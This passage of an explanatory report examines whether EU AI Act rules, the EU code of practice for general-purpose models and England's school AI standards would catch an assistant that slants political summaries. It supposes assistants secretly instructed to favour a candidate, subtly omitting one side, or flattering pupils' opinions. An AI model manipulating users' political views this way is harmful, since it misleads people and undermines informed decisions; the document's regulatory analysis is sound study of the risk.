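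A system breaks the rule on manipulation only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

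Because of the words "aim or effect", regulators don't have to prove that a company wanted to change anyone's decisions. But an accurate summary with an accidental slant probably doesn't count as a purposefully manipulative technique. Even if the company slanted it deliberately, a student who ends up thinking less of some strikers hasn't necessarily made any decision, and it would be hard to call her new opinion significant harm.

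A secret instruction to favour one candidate would be a stronger case, but regulators would still have to show that it changed decisions, or was likely to, and that the result was harmful enough. This could be difficult, since even the eight-week experiment could barely detect a shift in opinion. Enforcement may also be uneven. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes supervision as "highly fragmented and decentralized".

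The EU amended the Act in July 2026. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, reports that the amendment added two paragraphs to Article 5. These new bans, in force since 2 December, target sexual images rather than political influence.

Since 2 August 2026, another part of the Act, Article 50, has required chatbots to tell users that they are AI. Essentially the same label made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They suggest that the EU's rules on political advertising would be a better model, because those rules require advertisements to name their sponsors. The advertising rules don't govern chatbots.

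### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

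The code's description of manipulation includes changing the beliefs of large populations through persuasion or deception, especially when people can't detect the influence. A coordinated, hidden slant in a popular assistant could fit this description even if the assistant said nothing false. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed its safety chapter, which covers manipulation, and Meta refused to sign the code.

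The code probably offers limited protection against a slanted summary. Companies carry out the assessments themselves, and an owner who secretly slants an assistant is unlikely to report it. A company could also cite the tiny effect in the eight-week experiment as evidence that the risk is acceptable. The code is better suited to a company that wants to stop others from misusing its model.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models don't require political balance. US procurement rules address neutrality or objectivity, but only for what the federal government buys.

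### Standards for schools in England

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, updated in January 2026, cover AI products for schools and colleges in England. Under the standards, products should not use "manipulative or persuasive strategies", such as flattery, unjustified confidence, pressure to conform, and deceiving or misleading the user.

Political balance isn't mentioned. A summary that leaves out the workers' grievance might count as misleading, but a supplier could reply that its sentences are all true and that any summary has to omit something. The ban on flattery is more clearly relevant to an assistant that tells each pupil her political opinions are right.

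Some other standards could help expose a slant, although the department wrote them for different purposes. Suppliers should test new versions before release, prevent unauthorised changes to how a product works, and provide a way to complain about safety problems. Products for pupils should also record prompts and responses. With proper protection for pupils' privacy, a school could use those records to check what an assistant had told a whole class about a strike. This check would be much harder if pupils used an app on their own phones.

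Many products should also give hints before full answers and wait for the pupil to attempt the task. This might lead pupils to copy fewer ready-made paragraphs. But the department lists the products this especially applies to, and the list leaves out research and writing aids, the tools most likely to summarise a political event.

The standards are guidance, not law. In a written answer in April 2026, a minister said the department was encouraging companies to comply (Parallel Parliament, *Primary Education*, 2026). In November the government published plans to run its own certification scheme. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that taking part may become a legal requirement if too few companies join. The plans cover AI tutoring tools, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). Certification would focus on whether products meet safety requirements,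 so a certified AI tutor could still be politically slanted unless the final scheme adds a test for balance.

An older law, the Education Act 1996, fits the problem better. It requires state schools maintained by local authorities to take reasonable steps to offer pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views when political issues come up. Similar rules apply to academies, which are state-funded but independent of local authorities. Handing out an AI summary of a strike could breach this duty even if every sentence is accurate, because the summary could leave out one side's arguments. But the duty falls on the school, not the company that supplies the assistant, and a teacher who doesn't know what the summary left out has no reason to correct it.
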